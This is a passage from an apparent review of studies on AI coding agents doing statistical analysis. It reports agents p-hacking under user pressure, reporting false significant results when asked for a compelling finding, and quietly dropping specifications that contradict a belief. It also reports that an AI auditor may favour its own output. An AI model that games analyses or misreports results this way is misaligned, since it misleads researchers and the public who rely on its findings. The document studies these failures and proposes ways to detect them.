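| Persona | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 Coder | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 8 | 21 | 13 | 31 | 21 |
| Neutral | 5 | 29 | 19 | 29 | 23 |
| Enthusiastic | 3 | 21 | 17 | 31 | 22 |
| Confirmation-seeking | 41 | 39 | 33 | 82 | 53 |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 48 | 32 | 57 | 84 | 57 |
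| All personas | 18 | 28 | 26 | 48 | 34 |

Even with neutral instructions, nearly a quarter of the runs failed. Many failures had nothing to do with bias. Of the excluded Qwen runs, 38 per cent had truncated reports and 42 per cent involved basic errors such as using the wrong variable. These rates come from 2025 models and may have little relevance to current ones. They also depend heavily on the model, with Sonnet failing in only 5 per cent of runs under the neutral prompt.

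The audit rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, but some may have failed because they followed instructions. Those agents were instructed to use one-sided tests, while the auditor's scoring guide called for two-sided p-values. The auditor may also have known which agents had been instructed to p-hack, since a full conversation would normally include the opening prompt. If so, the exclusion rates partly reflect the auditor's reaction to the prompt and exaggerate its ability to recognize p-hacking from the analysis alone.

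### How far the instructions moved the conclusions

The valid runs disagreed widely. Their estimates for the survey question ranged from negative to positive, and in all three datasets some runs supported the hypothesis while others did not.

The instructions explain part of this disagreement. Bertran and colleagues compared runs that passed the audit under the sceptical and strongly confirmation-seeking personas. The share supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points for the surveys and 66 for the coding trial, with the red-card data in between.

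The agents reached their results by different methods. In the coding trial, strongly confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers much more often than sceptical ones. With the surveys, the confirmation-seeking agents tended to use simple unweighted regressions, while sceptical agents usually used weights, which gave more conservative standard errors. With the red-card data, the main difference was whether the standard errors accounted for the same player appearing in many rows.

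A rough calculation shows why that last choice matters. If each player has m rows whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, treating the rows as independent understates the variance of the skin-tone effect by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten rows per player and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the correct standard error is about 1.4 times as large. An estimate 2.2 standard errors from zero (p = 0.03) is then 1.6 standard errors from zero (p = 0.11). The estimate stays the same, but an agent would probably change its conclusion.

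Auditing reduced the effect of the instructions. The p-values of the two confirmation-seeking personas were much further below those of the other personas before filtering than after. Their rejected runs more often contained sample restrictions that changed the effect or searches for a better specification. The audit therefore removed some of the most aggressive p-hacking, but gaps of 34 to 66 points remained.

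The p-values are a less reliable measure of this than the conclusions. Bertran and colleagues converted two-sided p-values to one-sided ones, using p/2 if the estimate had the predicted sign and 1 − p/2 otherwise. If a confirmation-seeking agent had already reported a one-sided p-value, as its prompt requested, the conversion would have halved it a second time. Bertran and colleagues report a clear shift in p-values for the other two datasets but not for the surveys, where the conclusions still differed by 34 points. Some of that gap may have arisen when the agents interpreted their results, as happened with Claude Code in the immigration experiment.

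Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had little effect. The p-values and exclusion rates were fairly similar under the sceptical, neutral and enthusiastic personas. Most of the change came from telling agents to search for support. Breznau and colleagues likewise found that human researchers' beliefs and attitudes explained little of the variation in their results. The similarity across personas is reassuring for a user who mentions a hunch in passing, but the enthusiastic prompt also told the agent to stick to sound practice, and a user's message might not.

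Amazon Science's *Agentic Forking Path*, the published code for the experiment, includes a test for p-hacking based on the audit. The test uses the "compliance gap", which is the share of rejected confirmation-seeking runs that support the hypothesis minus the share of accepted ones that do. If 80 per cent of the rejected runs and 40 per cent of the accepted ones support it, the gap is 40 points. According to the documentation, that is a sign of specification search, while a gap near zero is no evidence of p-hacking. But each successful search the auditor misses adds a supportive run to the accepted group, which shrinks the gap. A small gap could therefore mean either that the agents did not p-hack or that the auditor could not tell when they did.

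### Rerunning one team's documented specification

In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the specification documented by Pope and Pope, one of the 29 human red-card teams, and let the agents depart from it where they thought this was justified. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, but they still differed because the agents made their own choices about details the team had not described.

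Anyone can use this method to find out what a methods section leaves open. If 30 agents follow the same description and half of them drop players with no skin-tone rating while the others fill in an average, the description needs a sentence about missing ratings. The spread of the estimates shows how much that choice affects the result. An author could run the test before publication, while the missing detail is still easy to add. It might have exposed the four sample choices that the immigration paper left out.

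Agents will miss a gap in the description if all 30 fill it in the same way, because their estimates will agree even though a human reader might have filled it differently. Letting agents depart from the specification also makes the spread in their estimates harder to interpret, because it reflects both gaps in the description and disagreements about the method. A version that forbade departures would measure the gaps alone. The red-card data are an awkward test case because an agent that remembers the published result may recognize when its own estimate is close to it.

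### How accurate is the auditor?

Two of the researchers read a sample of the runs and found no disagreement with the auditor that would change the study's main conclusions. This supports the overall pattern but does not measure how often the auditor missed flaws or rejected sound work.

In fewer than 1 per cent of the analyses, the agent confused the direction of the hypothesis, for example by declaring support when the estimate had the wrong sign. The auditor did not consistently catch these errors, so the researchers corrected them with a simple program that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction. A rule like this costs less to run than a language model and reliably detects a wrong sign, so it makes sense to use rules for whatever they can check and save the auditor for questions of judgement.

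Bertran and colleagues describe the auditor as distinct from the analyst models, but the auditor, Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. Other research has found that models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives this as a reason not to let a model evaluate itself. Sonnet's runs had the lowest exclusion rate, possibly because of this bias or because Sonnet was the best analyst. However, the auditor rejected 41 per cent of Sonnet's confirmation-seeking runs, a higher share than for Haiku or Qwen3 235B, so it did not approve everything Sonnet wrote. Auditing the same traces with another developer's model would help to separate the two explanations.

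The scoring guide has its own weaknesses. It gives full marks for robustness to "multiple thoughtful checks with consistent conclusions". The confirmation-seeking prompt asked for a short set of supportive checks, so an agent that left out unfavourable ones could score higher than one that reported mixed results. Other reviewers might disagree about whether an unweighted survey regression is a minor or major issue, and their answer would change which runs count as valid. Bertran and colleagues accept that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards chosen, and they leave open how to evaluate AI auditors.

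Later studies have begun to measure how often such auditors are wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* summarizes several of them. Chelate and Heuer (2026) planted flaws in statistical workflows, and the AI reviewers found almost all of them but also flagged 17 to 50 per cent of the correct scripts. If 20 of 100 analyses were flawed and an auditor caught all 20, at those rates it would also flag 14 to 40 of the 80 sound ones. A third to three fifths of the flagged analyses would then be flawed.

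In Bertran and colleagues' study, an auditor that rejected sound analyses at random would waste runs but not bias the results. If it were more likely to reject sound analyses with surprising results, the surviving estimates would agree more than they should. This is a particular risk with the red-card data, because the auditor may have been trained on the published answer.

An audit's accuracy also depends on what the auditor can read. In a study by Luo and colleagues (2025), described in the same summary, an AI auditor detected problems in automated research projects far better with the logs and code than with the paper alone. In a test by Son and colleagues (2025), models given only manuscripts found at most 21.1 per cent of the serious errors, and at most 6.1 per cent of the errors they reported were real. These results support Bertran and colleagues' decision to give the auditor the full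 trace.

More detail can have a drawback, though. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge work on 19 compliance tasks and varied how elaborate the accompanying trace was. Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught nearly all the errors, whatever the trace looked like. But elaborate traces made some of the models more likely to reject work, including correct work. The evidence of an error was always visible in these tasks. In a trace with a hundred rounds of code, an auditor may have to work out for itself that two steps are inconsistent, so its detection rate could be much lower.

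To measure how often an auditor misses false claims, researchers need to know in advance which claims are false. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants false claims in research reports and asks an auditor to label every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The benchmark varies the trace while keeping the auditor the same, and a control condition removes the trace. A similar test on statistical analyses could plant an undisclosed outlier rule or a discarded regression and count how often the auditor finds it.

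### A sound run chosen from many

Even a perfect auditor of single runs would miss one easy form of p-hacking, in which a user runs a neutral agent many times, keeps the report with the preferred answer and deletes the others. The auditor would find nothing wrong in the chosen trace because the selection happened outside it.

If 10 per cent of sound runs support the hypothesis, a user who makes 20 runs has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one that does. Gao and Xiao paid roughly $3 per run, so 20 runs would cost about $60. The user would not need to write a biased prompt, and the published trace would show an agent doing careful work.

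Detecting this requires a record of every run, including the ones the user discarded. The auditor could then check whether the published result was typical. A user who controls the record can delete runs from it, so it is more convincing if somebody else keeps it. Alternatively, the user can commit in advance to a number of runs and a rule for combining them.

### Reporting the distribution and the prompts

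Bertran and colleagues propose reporting a distribution of analyses instead of a single result. A researcher would run many agents with different models and personas, audit their analyses, and show how the estimates and conclusions vary and which choices go with which answers. They argue that reasonable analyses are now so easy to produce that the main danger is selective reporting.

Such a distribution depends on the mix of personas. If 30 per cent of neutral runs and 80 per cent of strongly confirmation-seeking runs supported a hypothesis, an equal mix would give 55 per cent. None of these percentages is the probability that the hypothesis is true. Showing each persona separately is more informative, with the neutral runs as the main result and the biased runs as a test of how far someone could push the answer.

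Because instructions can change the conclusion so much, readers also need to see them. Bertran and colleagues print all their prompts in full, and their code saves the hypothesis, settings and transcripts with the results of each batch of runs. The equivalent for an ordinary analysis would be to publish the complete prompt, the exact model and its settings, the number of runs and the rule for excluding any of them. Without the prompt, someone reading a report from a strongly confirmation-seeking run might have no way of knowing that the agent was told to p-hack and to conceal it.

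A published prompt is useful only if it is the one that shaped the analysis. A user could have a confirmation-seeking agent find a favourable specification, then give it to a new agent as a neutral, detailed plan. The second agent's prompt and trace would show no sign of the search, so an auditor could discover it only by reading the first agent's trace.

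## Asking agents for a significant result

A user with a disappointing result is more likely to ask an agent for a significant one than to write a paragraph in capital letters telling it to maximize the evidence, as Bertran and colleagues did for their strongest confirmation-seeking persona. Asher and colleagues (2026) tested such requests in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, using published studies that had found little or no effect.

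### Four null results

Asher and colleagues took datasets from four political-science studies, each with a different research design. Claude Code and Codex analyzed every dataset under two framings of the research and four instructions that put increasing pressure on the agent to find a significant result. The experiment had 640 sessions, an average of ten for each of the 64 combinations of agent, dataset, framing and instruction.

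Published null results work well for this test because their estimates provide a benchmark near zero. If an agent finds a large effect in the same data, the most likely cause is its choice of specification.

According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and when the user asked outright for significant results, which they refused to produce because they considered it scientific misconduct. But when an instruction presented searching through specifications as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents did so systematically. How much the estimates grew depended on how much flexibility the research design allowed.

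The refusals therefore depended more on the stated purpose of the request than on the work involved. The same set of specifications can serve a multiverse analysis or p-hacking, depending on whether the user reports all the estimates or only the largest. An agent cannot know which the user will do, and refusing every such request would block legitimate work. The agent could instead run the specifications and return all the estimates together, with the published one marked.

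*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), the benchmark that accompanied the immigration experiment, used a related nudge, encouraging agents to try alternative approaches and choose the one closest to the original result. Accuracy per task rose from 93.4 to 94.1 per cent for Claude Code and from 62.1 to 74.1 per cent for Codex. These gains offer limited reassurance because accuracy in a reproduction task is naturally measured against the published result, so an agent that searched for the published number would also score higher.

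Newer agents can produce false findings in response to a simple request. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a p-value of 0.05 or less between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a valid test chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent. The agents could choose the question as well as the method, so they could try far more analyses than an agent with a fixed hypothesis.

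Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem, because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. If an agent looks at 40 relationships in a chart, tests the five most promising and multiplies its smallest p-value by five, it has corrected for five tests when it effectively made 40.

### Pressure on a finished set of numbers

A request for significance could also change how an agent interprets its results. In the immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues found that a confirmatory instruction reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts but moved its estimates much less. Balani and Panda tested interpretation alone by giving a model a finished summary of statistics, so it had no specifications to search. They collected 480 reports on four patterns of data, and another model compared each report with the correct reading. The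 table gives the percentage of reports whose factual conclusion was wrong.

| Pattern in the data | Neutral request | Asked to look for significance | Asked for harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Apparent effect with another cause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect, large sample | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| No clear effect, sample too small to tell | 3 | 100 | 70 |

Most of the reports behind the 100 per cent figure did not claim an effect. They called the result a credible null, even though the sample was too small to show whether there was an effect. The judge found that only five of all 480 reports presented a result more favourably than the data allowed. Harsh criticism did more harm to the reporting of the real effect, which the model dismissed as suspect in 29 of 30 reports.

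These results suggest that a request for significance is most dangerous when the agent can still choose the analysis. However, each pattern had only one summary, so the 30 reports in each cell all interpret the same numbers. An agent that has run its own analyses may have many mixed estimates to weigh, which makes a biased conclusion much easier to reach.

### Why a trial leaves less room

Many of the choices in analysing an observational study concern how to make treated and untreated people comparable. A randomised trial assigns treatment at random, so the two groups are already comparable apart from chance differences.

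Take the decision whether to adjust for age. In an ordinary regression of the outcome on treatment, adding age changes the estimated effect by

γ × d

where γ is the relationship between age and the outcome among people with the same treatment, and d is the difference in average age between the treated and untreated groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, γ is 0.3 and all quantities are in standard deviations. In an observational study, the treated people might be half a standard deviation older. Adjusting for age then moves the estimate by 0.15, which is more than three times its standard error of about 0.045. In a trial, d differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 0.045, so the same choice moves the estimate by about 0.013, or a third of a standard error.

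A sample a hundred times larger would shrink the typical chance difference in the trial to a tenth of its size, but the treated people in the observational study would still be half a standard deviation older. If an agent tried many sets of covariates, nearly all the estimates from a large trial would be close together, but those from an observational study could be far apart.

Human researchers have used this freedom. According to *Identification Design* (2025), Lenz and Sahn found that over 30 per cent of sampled observational studies in the *American Journal of Political Science* reached significance only with added covariates. Those studies neither disclosed nor justified the resulting increase in the effect. Trials also face stricter rules than observational studies. The American Economic Association requires authors to register field experiments before submitting them to its journals.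 The CONSORT guidelines ask authors to report departures from the planned outcomes and analyses.

The analyst of a randomised experiment still has to choose which outcome to report, which subgroup to examine and what to do with extreme values. Simmons and colleagues found high false-positive rates in simulated experiments, and the personas in Bertran and colleagues' study shifted conclusions most in the trial of AI help with coding. Asher and colleagues had only one dataset for each design, so the designs may also have differed in sample size or the number of available variables.

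An experiment in *Claude Code 45*, by the economist Scott Cunningham (2026), gives more direct evidence because it kept the data the same and changed the permitted methods. Cunningham gave 300 agents data on minimum wages and employment in US states. A third read a summary of four papers that found job losses, a third read a summary of four that found no effect, and the rest read neither.

The first 150 agents could use only one method, Callaway and Sant'Anna's form of difference-in-differences. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. If teenage employment falls from 40 to 38 per cent in states that raise the minimum wage and from 41 to 40 per cent in states that do not, the estimated effect is −1 percentage point. Callaway and Sant'Anna's version needs a comparison group that has had no increase, so an agent cannot use it across a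 federal increase that affects every state. It also treats a 50-cent rise and a one-dollar rise as the same event.

With these restrictions, the three groups produced broadly similar distributions of estimates. All 150 agents used the required method, 97 per cent studied teenage employment and none adjusted for covariates. Agents that had read about job losses still produced somewhat lower estimates on average, mainly because they studied more increases after 2009.

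The other 150 agents could choose among three methods. One was two-way fixed effects, a regression that adjusts for each state and year but can use states that have already had an increase as comparisons. Agents that had read about job losses chose it about 24 percentage points more often than the others, and their estimates were more negative on average. Cunningham traces the difference mainly to longer periods that included federal increases and to the use of the wage's size instead of a yes-or-no indicator. These choices also changed the quantity being estimated. The agents could make these choices without breaking any instructions, and a reader of a single report would see an ordinary regression.

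### Ability and integrity

A published null result comes from one analysis path, so it cannot establish the true effect. Allen and Peterson simulated hospital-merger data with a known effect, which let them measure two properties of a model separately. They call the ability to reach the correct conclusion "intelligence" and the ability to keep it when the user hints at a preferred answer "integrity".

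The data covered prices in six departments at 50 hospitals over 60 months. Eighteen hospitals merged, at slightly different times. Prices at those hospitals then rose gradually by 8 per cent in cardiology, 10 per cent in maternity and 7 per cent in emergency care, and did not rise in the other three departments. The final increase averaged about 4.2 per cent across the six departments. A competent analysis that pooled all departments and months would find only 1.8 to 2.2 per cent, because it would include departments with no effect and months before the full increase.

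Fourteen models received the same data under three framings. In the first, the user wanted to determine the effect; in the second, to show that prices rose; and in the third, to show that they did not. The four Gemini models ran 15 times under each framing because of their cost, and the other ten ran 30 times. Allen and Peterson then repeated all the runs with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

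They measured intelligence by the size of a model's errors under the neutral framing. For integrity, they calculated how much the average estimate fell when the user wanted no effect:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

A model whose estimate was 4 per cent under the neutral framing and 1 per cent under pressure would have a compliance of 0.75. Allen and Peterson averaged compliance over the departments and reversed the sign to get an integrity score, so a higher score means a more stable estimate.

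Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models, but their estimates fell sharply when they were pressed to find no effect. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. The same pattern appeared in the shop data. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model has more opportunities to satisfy a user if it recognizes more ways to analyze the data and more of what the user implies.

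Pressure to find an effect sometimes led models to a better method. Few models noticed that the price increases built up gradually, and those that did were disproportionately advanced models whose user wanted to show a rise. Looking at later months makes the estimate larger but also closer to the true final effect. Because the same pressure can also lead to a bad analysis, a reader would need to know why the agent chose its method.

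The evidence for the trade-off comes from 14 models from four companies, and the integrity score measures the effect of pressure in only one direction. The score also mixes estimates with conclusions, because a response that concluded "no effect" could count as an estimate of zero. A model might have calculated 1.8 per cent under both framings but described it differently. Some of the measured loss of integrity could therefore reflect how models interpreted their results, although Allen and Peterson also found that the models changed their methods.

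### Looking for a jump at the threshold

Researchers chose the hints and requests in these experiments. The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich has produced a large body of agent-written research without such hints or requests. *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes the lab's Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which David Yanagizawa-Drott launched. Claude Code does most of the work on each paper, other models write referee reports, and Gemini 3 Flash compares the papers with research from leading economics journals.

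Cunningham collected 651 of these papers, which he describes in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* as fully automated, and had an OpenAI model classify them. He wanted to know, among other things, whether their authors p-hacked. One common test looks for bunching, an excess of test statistics just above the significance threshold.

A z-score (the estimate over its standard error) above 1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. This threshold is a convention, so a large collection of results should have about as many z-scores just below 1.96 as just above it. Suppose 40 results fall between 1.86 and 1.96, and 70 between 1.96 and 2.06. If each of the 110 were equally likely to fall on either side, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. One would expect such a split if analysts kept changing a specification until the result became significant and then stopped.

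Cunningham's post claimed to find evidence of p-hacking, but he later retracted the claim because the apparent evidence was a rounding artifact, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a catalogue of his newsletter. The 651 papers therefore provide no evidence from bunching that the agents p-hacked, though the retraction does not show that they didn't. The description of the papers' methods still stands. Most papers used difference-in-differences, and they usually named their estimand.

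Because papers print only a few decimal places, rounding can create a bunch of z values just above the significance threshold of 1.96 and a gap just below it. A printed estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z of exactly 2, although the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Estimates of 0.04 and 0.06 with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03, respectively, also give exactly 2. With two decimal places, no standard error of 0.07 or less can give a z between 1.86 and 1.96. Calculating z from the unrounded output avoids the problem, which is fairly easy when an agent leaves working code.

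Even with exact numbers, a bunching test can miss heavy p-hacking. Suppose an agent always runs 20 independent tests of non-existent effects and reports the one with the largest absolute z. It will report a significant result 64 per cent of the time. Yet the numbers of results just below and just above 1.96 will differ by only about 4 per cent, because the agent does not stop when it crosses the threshold. An agent that searches for a negative sign, or for a null result, may also leave no excess above 1.96.

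P-values can cluster just below the significance threshold for reasons other than p-hacking. If journals reject papers with results just short of significance, published p-values will cluster there even if no author p-hacked. A test for this clustering needs many results, so it cannot identify which paper is at fault.

The agent's own files can show more about a single paper. *Claude Code 50* describes a log that Claude Code keeps of its work on a project, including abandoned analyses. According to Personal Learnings, these logs showed that agents in the minimum-wage experiment quietly dropped specifications that contradicted the findings they had read about. A bunching test would miss those specifications because it counts only reported results.

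Gunsilius and colleagues propose running the agent again on random subsamples of the data. They ask whether the agent is more likely to choose its reported analysis in subsamples where that analysis gives a small p-value. The selection multiplier, λ, is

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its result is at least as favourable as the reported one) / (overall chance of choosing it)

If the results do not influence the choice, λ is 1. If there is no real effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of p or less with probability p. By Bayes' rule, this probability is λ × p when the agent has chosen that analysis. With a λ of 2.42, a reported p of 0.03 becomes about 0.07.

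The figure of 2.42 comes from GPT-6-Luna's analysis of the data on immigration and welfare attitudes. The model was that much more likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant, even though it explicitly tried to limit its own search. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification.

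The method needs many runs, and the agent's habits must be stable enough to estimate. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without seeing the data. If a user rewrites the request after reading a result, rerunning the agent will not reproduce the user's decision to rewrite it. An agent that always chooses the same badly confounded regression would have a λ of 1, so the correction would leave its misleading p-value unchanged.

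## Agents given a belief and told to be rigorous

A user can bias an analysis without asking for a particular result. In July 2026, researchers published an experiment in which they gave each agent a belief about the question and told it to analyze the data rigorously. Agents with opposite beliefs often reported opposite findings, and most of the analyses passed review by statistical experts. The agents had to save every model they fitted, so the researchers could trace how the findings diverged. They also used the saved models to calculate a new statistic, the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have reported from the same data.

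### Ten rounds of ten models

The experiment covered four questions from different fields.

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and support for welfare | International survey, about 152,000 people, 1985–2016 | Against or for immigration |
| Coffee and health | US health survey of adults, 2013–2023 | Against or for coffee |
| Social media and teenagers' mental health | US survey of about 51,000 high-school students, 2019–2023 | Social media does harm, or doubt that it does |
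| Gut bacteria and body mass index | 5,912 participants in the American Gut Project | Gut bacteria matter, or doubt that they do |

The researchers ran 20 Claude Code agents on Sonnet 4.6 for each belief. One persona for the immigration question described a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks the evidence generally shows that immigration weakens support for redistribution. Another described a scientist with the opposite views. Neither persona included an instruction to look for a particular result.

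1. The agent fitted ten models. It had to vary the outcome, the measure of exposure (immigration, for example), the statistical method, the sample, the years, the construction of variables and the controls.
2. It looked at the results, explained what it would change and fitted ten more models. It repeated this until it had completed ten rounds.
3. It reviewed all 100 models and chose one as its headline finding, with a script that reproduced only that model.
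4. A second agent checked the chosen analysis and repaired errors in its statistical inference. A reviewer running on another developer's model, GPT-5.4, then passed or failed it, and the researchers counted only analyses that passed.

This procedure puts more pressure on the agent than a user who mentions an opinion once. Each of the ten rounds began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question". After seeing 100 results, the agent had to pick one and could not report the whole distribution. The experiment shows how a belief affects an agent that must search through results and then choose one. That may be why the findings differ from those of Alizadeh and colleagues, whose agents wrote a plan first and hardly changed their estimates when the prompt stated a belief.

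### Opposite answers from the same survey

For the immigration question, the agents estimated how much the probability of supporting government welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the pro-immigration agents' estimates were 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents', a difference of two percentage points of support. The researchers calculated a gap of 0.028 among human teams that had studied the same question, so the agents' gap was 72 per cent as large, based on unrounded figures.

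The size of an effect in these units depends on how an agent measures immigration. The foreign-born share of the population (the stock) can easily differ by 20 points between two countries, while net migration in a single year (the flow) seldom differs by more than a point or two. One point is therefore a small difference in stock but a very large one in flow, so agents that use flow will tend to report larger effects even if the relationship is no stronger.

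A z-score avoids this problem because it has no units, and it makes the gap look more serious. The anti-immigration agents had an average z of −2.3, which is significantly negative, and the pro-immigration agents had an average of 1.9, just short of significantly positive. The paper's main text gives the difference between the groups as 5.7, but Gunsilius and colleagues read 4.2 from its figure.

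The two groups of agents reported different effects even when the data contained no real relationship. To test this, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any systematic link with attitudes to welfare. Agents could still find significant results by chance, since about five of 100 models will be significant without any real effect, and these can include results in both directions. The gap also remained when every agent had to use the same outcome scale and measure immigration by the stock of immigrants, and when Codex replaced Claude Code.

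Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment in November 2026 with the original model and two newer ones.

| Model | Anti-immigration agents reporting a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents reporting a significant positive effect | Average z, anti minus pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, original experiment | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, repeated | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
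| Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | +0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | +0.2 |

At least on this question, the personas affected the older model but not the newer ones. However, GPT-6-Luna can still select results. When asked for a compelling finding, it reported a false one 98 per cent of the time. Asking an agent for a strong result now seems more dangerous than giving it a belief.

While repeating the study, Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the data file shared by the original researchers assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They suspect that the error arose when the original researchers prepared the file for release, and they rebuilt the file for their own runs. Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar gap on both versions, so the error probably doesn't explain the original result.

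### An uncertain human benchmark

The comparison with human teams is weaker than the figure of 72 per cent makes it appear. The researchers labelled teams "anti-immigration" if they believed that immigration reduces support for social policies, and "pro-immigration" if they doubted it. But a person can favour immigration and still think that it erodes support for the welfare state. In *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), George Borjas and Nate Breznau report that researchers' belief in the hypothesis and their attitude to immigration were almost unrelated (correlation −0.08). Belief also had no significant effect on the teams' estimates.

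Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, instead grouped the teams by whether their members wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. The average effect was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. The gap grew to 0.085 after adjusting for the members' academic disciplines, skills and experience. The agents' gap of 0.020 is 61 per cent of the unadjusted gap and 24 per cent of the adjusted one.

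The original many-analyst study found no such effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau attribute this to the study's regression, which adjusted for the teams' choices of method. For example, if anti-immigration teams prefer the stock measure, and this measure tends to give negative estimates, then comparing only teams that used the same measure would hide the influence ideology has through that choice.

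Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the new result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They found that the way Borjas and Breznau coded a variable had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted their conclusion. With the coding corrected, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. It was also insignificant in 81 of 84 alternative models, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post about their paper. The ideological gap among human researchers may therefore be mostly noise. This doesn't undermine the finding about agents, because the researchers in that study assigned the agents' beliefs and kept the rest of the task the same. But it leaves little basis for saying that the agents reproduced a known human bias.

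### Exploration and selection

A belief can affect a finding through exploration, by influencing which models the agent fits, and through selection, by influencing which of those models it reports. Borjas and Breznau could not separate the two in human teams because nobody had recorded the specifications that the teams tried and discarded. The agents' files contain every specification the agents tried, including those they discarded.

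Let Gₖ be the gap in round k, which is the average effect across the pro-immigration agents' models in that round minus the average across the anti-immigration agents' models. Let G_final be the gap between the results that the agents finally chose. The researchers then calculated

exploration = G₁₀ − G₁

selection = G_final − G₁₀

The gap between the two groups' average results was close to zero in the first round. It grew over the following rounds, as the agents read their results and designed new models. It widened again when each agent chose its headline finding, so both exploration and selection contributed.

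This calculation probably understates the effect of selection, because the agents could choose a model from any round. Suppose the gap rises in equal steps from 0 in round 1 to 0.009 in round 10, and the final gap is 0.020. The formulas attribute 0.009 to exploration and 0.011 to selection. But if the agents had picked at random from all 100 of their models, the average gap would have been only 0.0045, so selection added 0.0155.

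Exploration is itself a specification search, because earlier results guided every round after the first. Publishing all 100 models would remove the final choice of model, but the collection would still lean towards the agent's belief.

The traces include two agents with opposite beliefs that obtained the same negative estimate and interpreted it differently. An agent that expects immigration to weaken support has little reason to question such an estimate, while one that expects the opposite has reason to suspect a missing control or a poor measure and run another model. Checking a surprising result is good practice, but an agent that checks only results that contradict its belief will end up with a biased set of results. Each step in its trace could look sensible, so an auditor would have to ask whether the agent would have run the same check if the estimate had had the opposite sign.

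### Stocks, flows and countries

The researchers added 20 neutral agents and pooled the models from all 60 runs to find the range of possible answers to the immigration question. Of roughly 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed the AI review. Their estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, with 71 per cent below zero and a median of −0.0017.

The measure of immigration mattered most. With the other choices held constant, using the stock multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, while using the flow multiplied them by 5.3. If half of the specifications would otherwise give positive estimates, using the stock would reduce that share to about 10 per cent, and using the flow would raise it to about 84 per cent.

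How specifications handled countries had a smaller effect. Specifications that pooled all countries had 1.4 times the odds of a positive estimate. Those that adjusted for each country's stable characteristics, and so compared each country with itself over time, had 0.75 times the odds.

These choices partly determine which question the agent answers. The stock is the number of immigrants living in a country, and the flow is the number of people who arrive over a period minus the number who leave. The public could respond differently to each. As with dollars and shares in the market data, the user's question did not specify which to use, and an agent could defend either.

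The agents' beliefs affected which measure they tried. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and 0.62 times the odds of using stocks. More generally, pro-immigration agents favoured options that tended to give more positive results (a rank correlation of 0.72). The two groups still tried many of the same options, and their specification curves overlapped substantially.

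Borjas and Breznau describe a similar pattern among people. Five choices, including whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow and whether to use every available country, accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the gap between the results of pro- and anti-immigration teams, depending on how ideology was measured. No single choice explained much, so the effect came from combinations of choices. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right that the overall gap is not robust, this breakdown isn't robust either.

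The researchers also trained a program to predict the sign of an agent's estimate from a description of its specification. Given one specification that produced a positive estimate and one that produced a negative estimate, it ranked the positive one higher 92 per cent of the time. In principle, a reader could use such a program to detect that someone had chosen methods likely to give a positive answer. The 92 per cent figure may be too high, because the researchers appear to have split specifications from the same run between training and testing. Ten models from one round can be nearly identical, so the program may have been tested on specifications very similar to those it was trained on.

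### What the reviewers could see

Across the four questions, 86 per cent of the agents' final analyses passed the AI review. The researchers also took ten analyses from each question and had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics rate each one. At least two of the three reviewers passed 78 per cent of these analyses, or 31 of 40. With so few analyses, the true rate could plausibly be between about 62 and 88 per cent.

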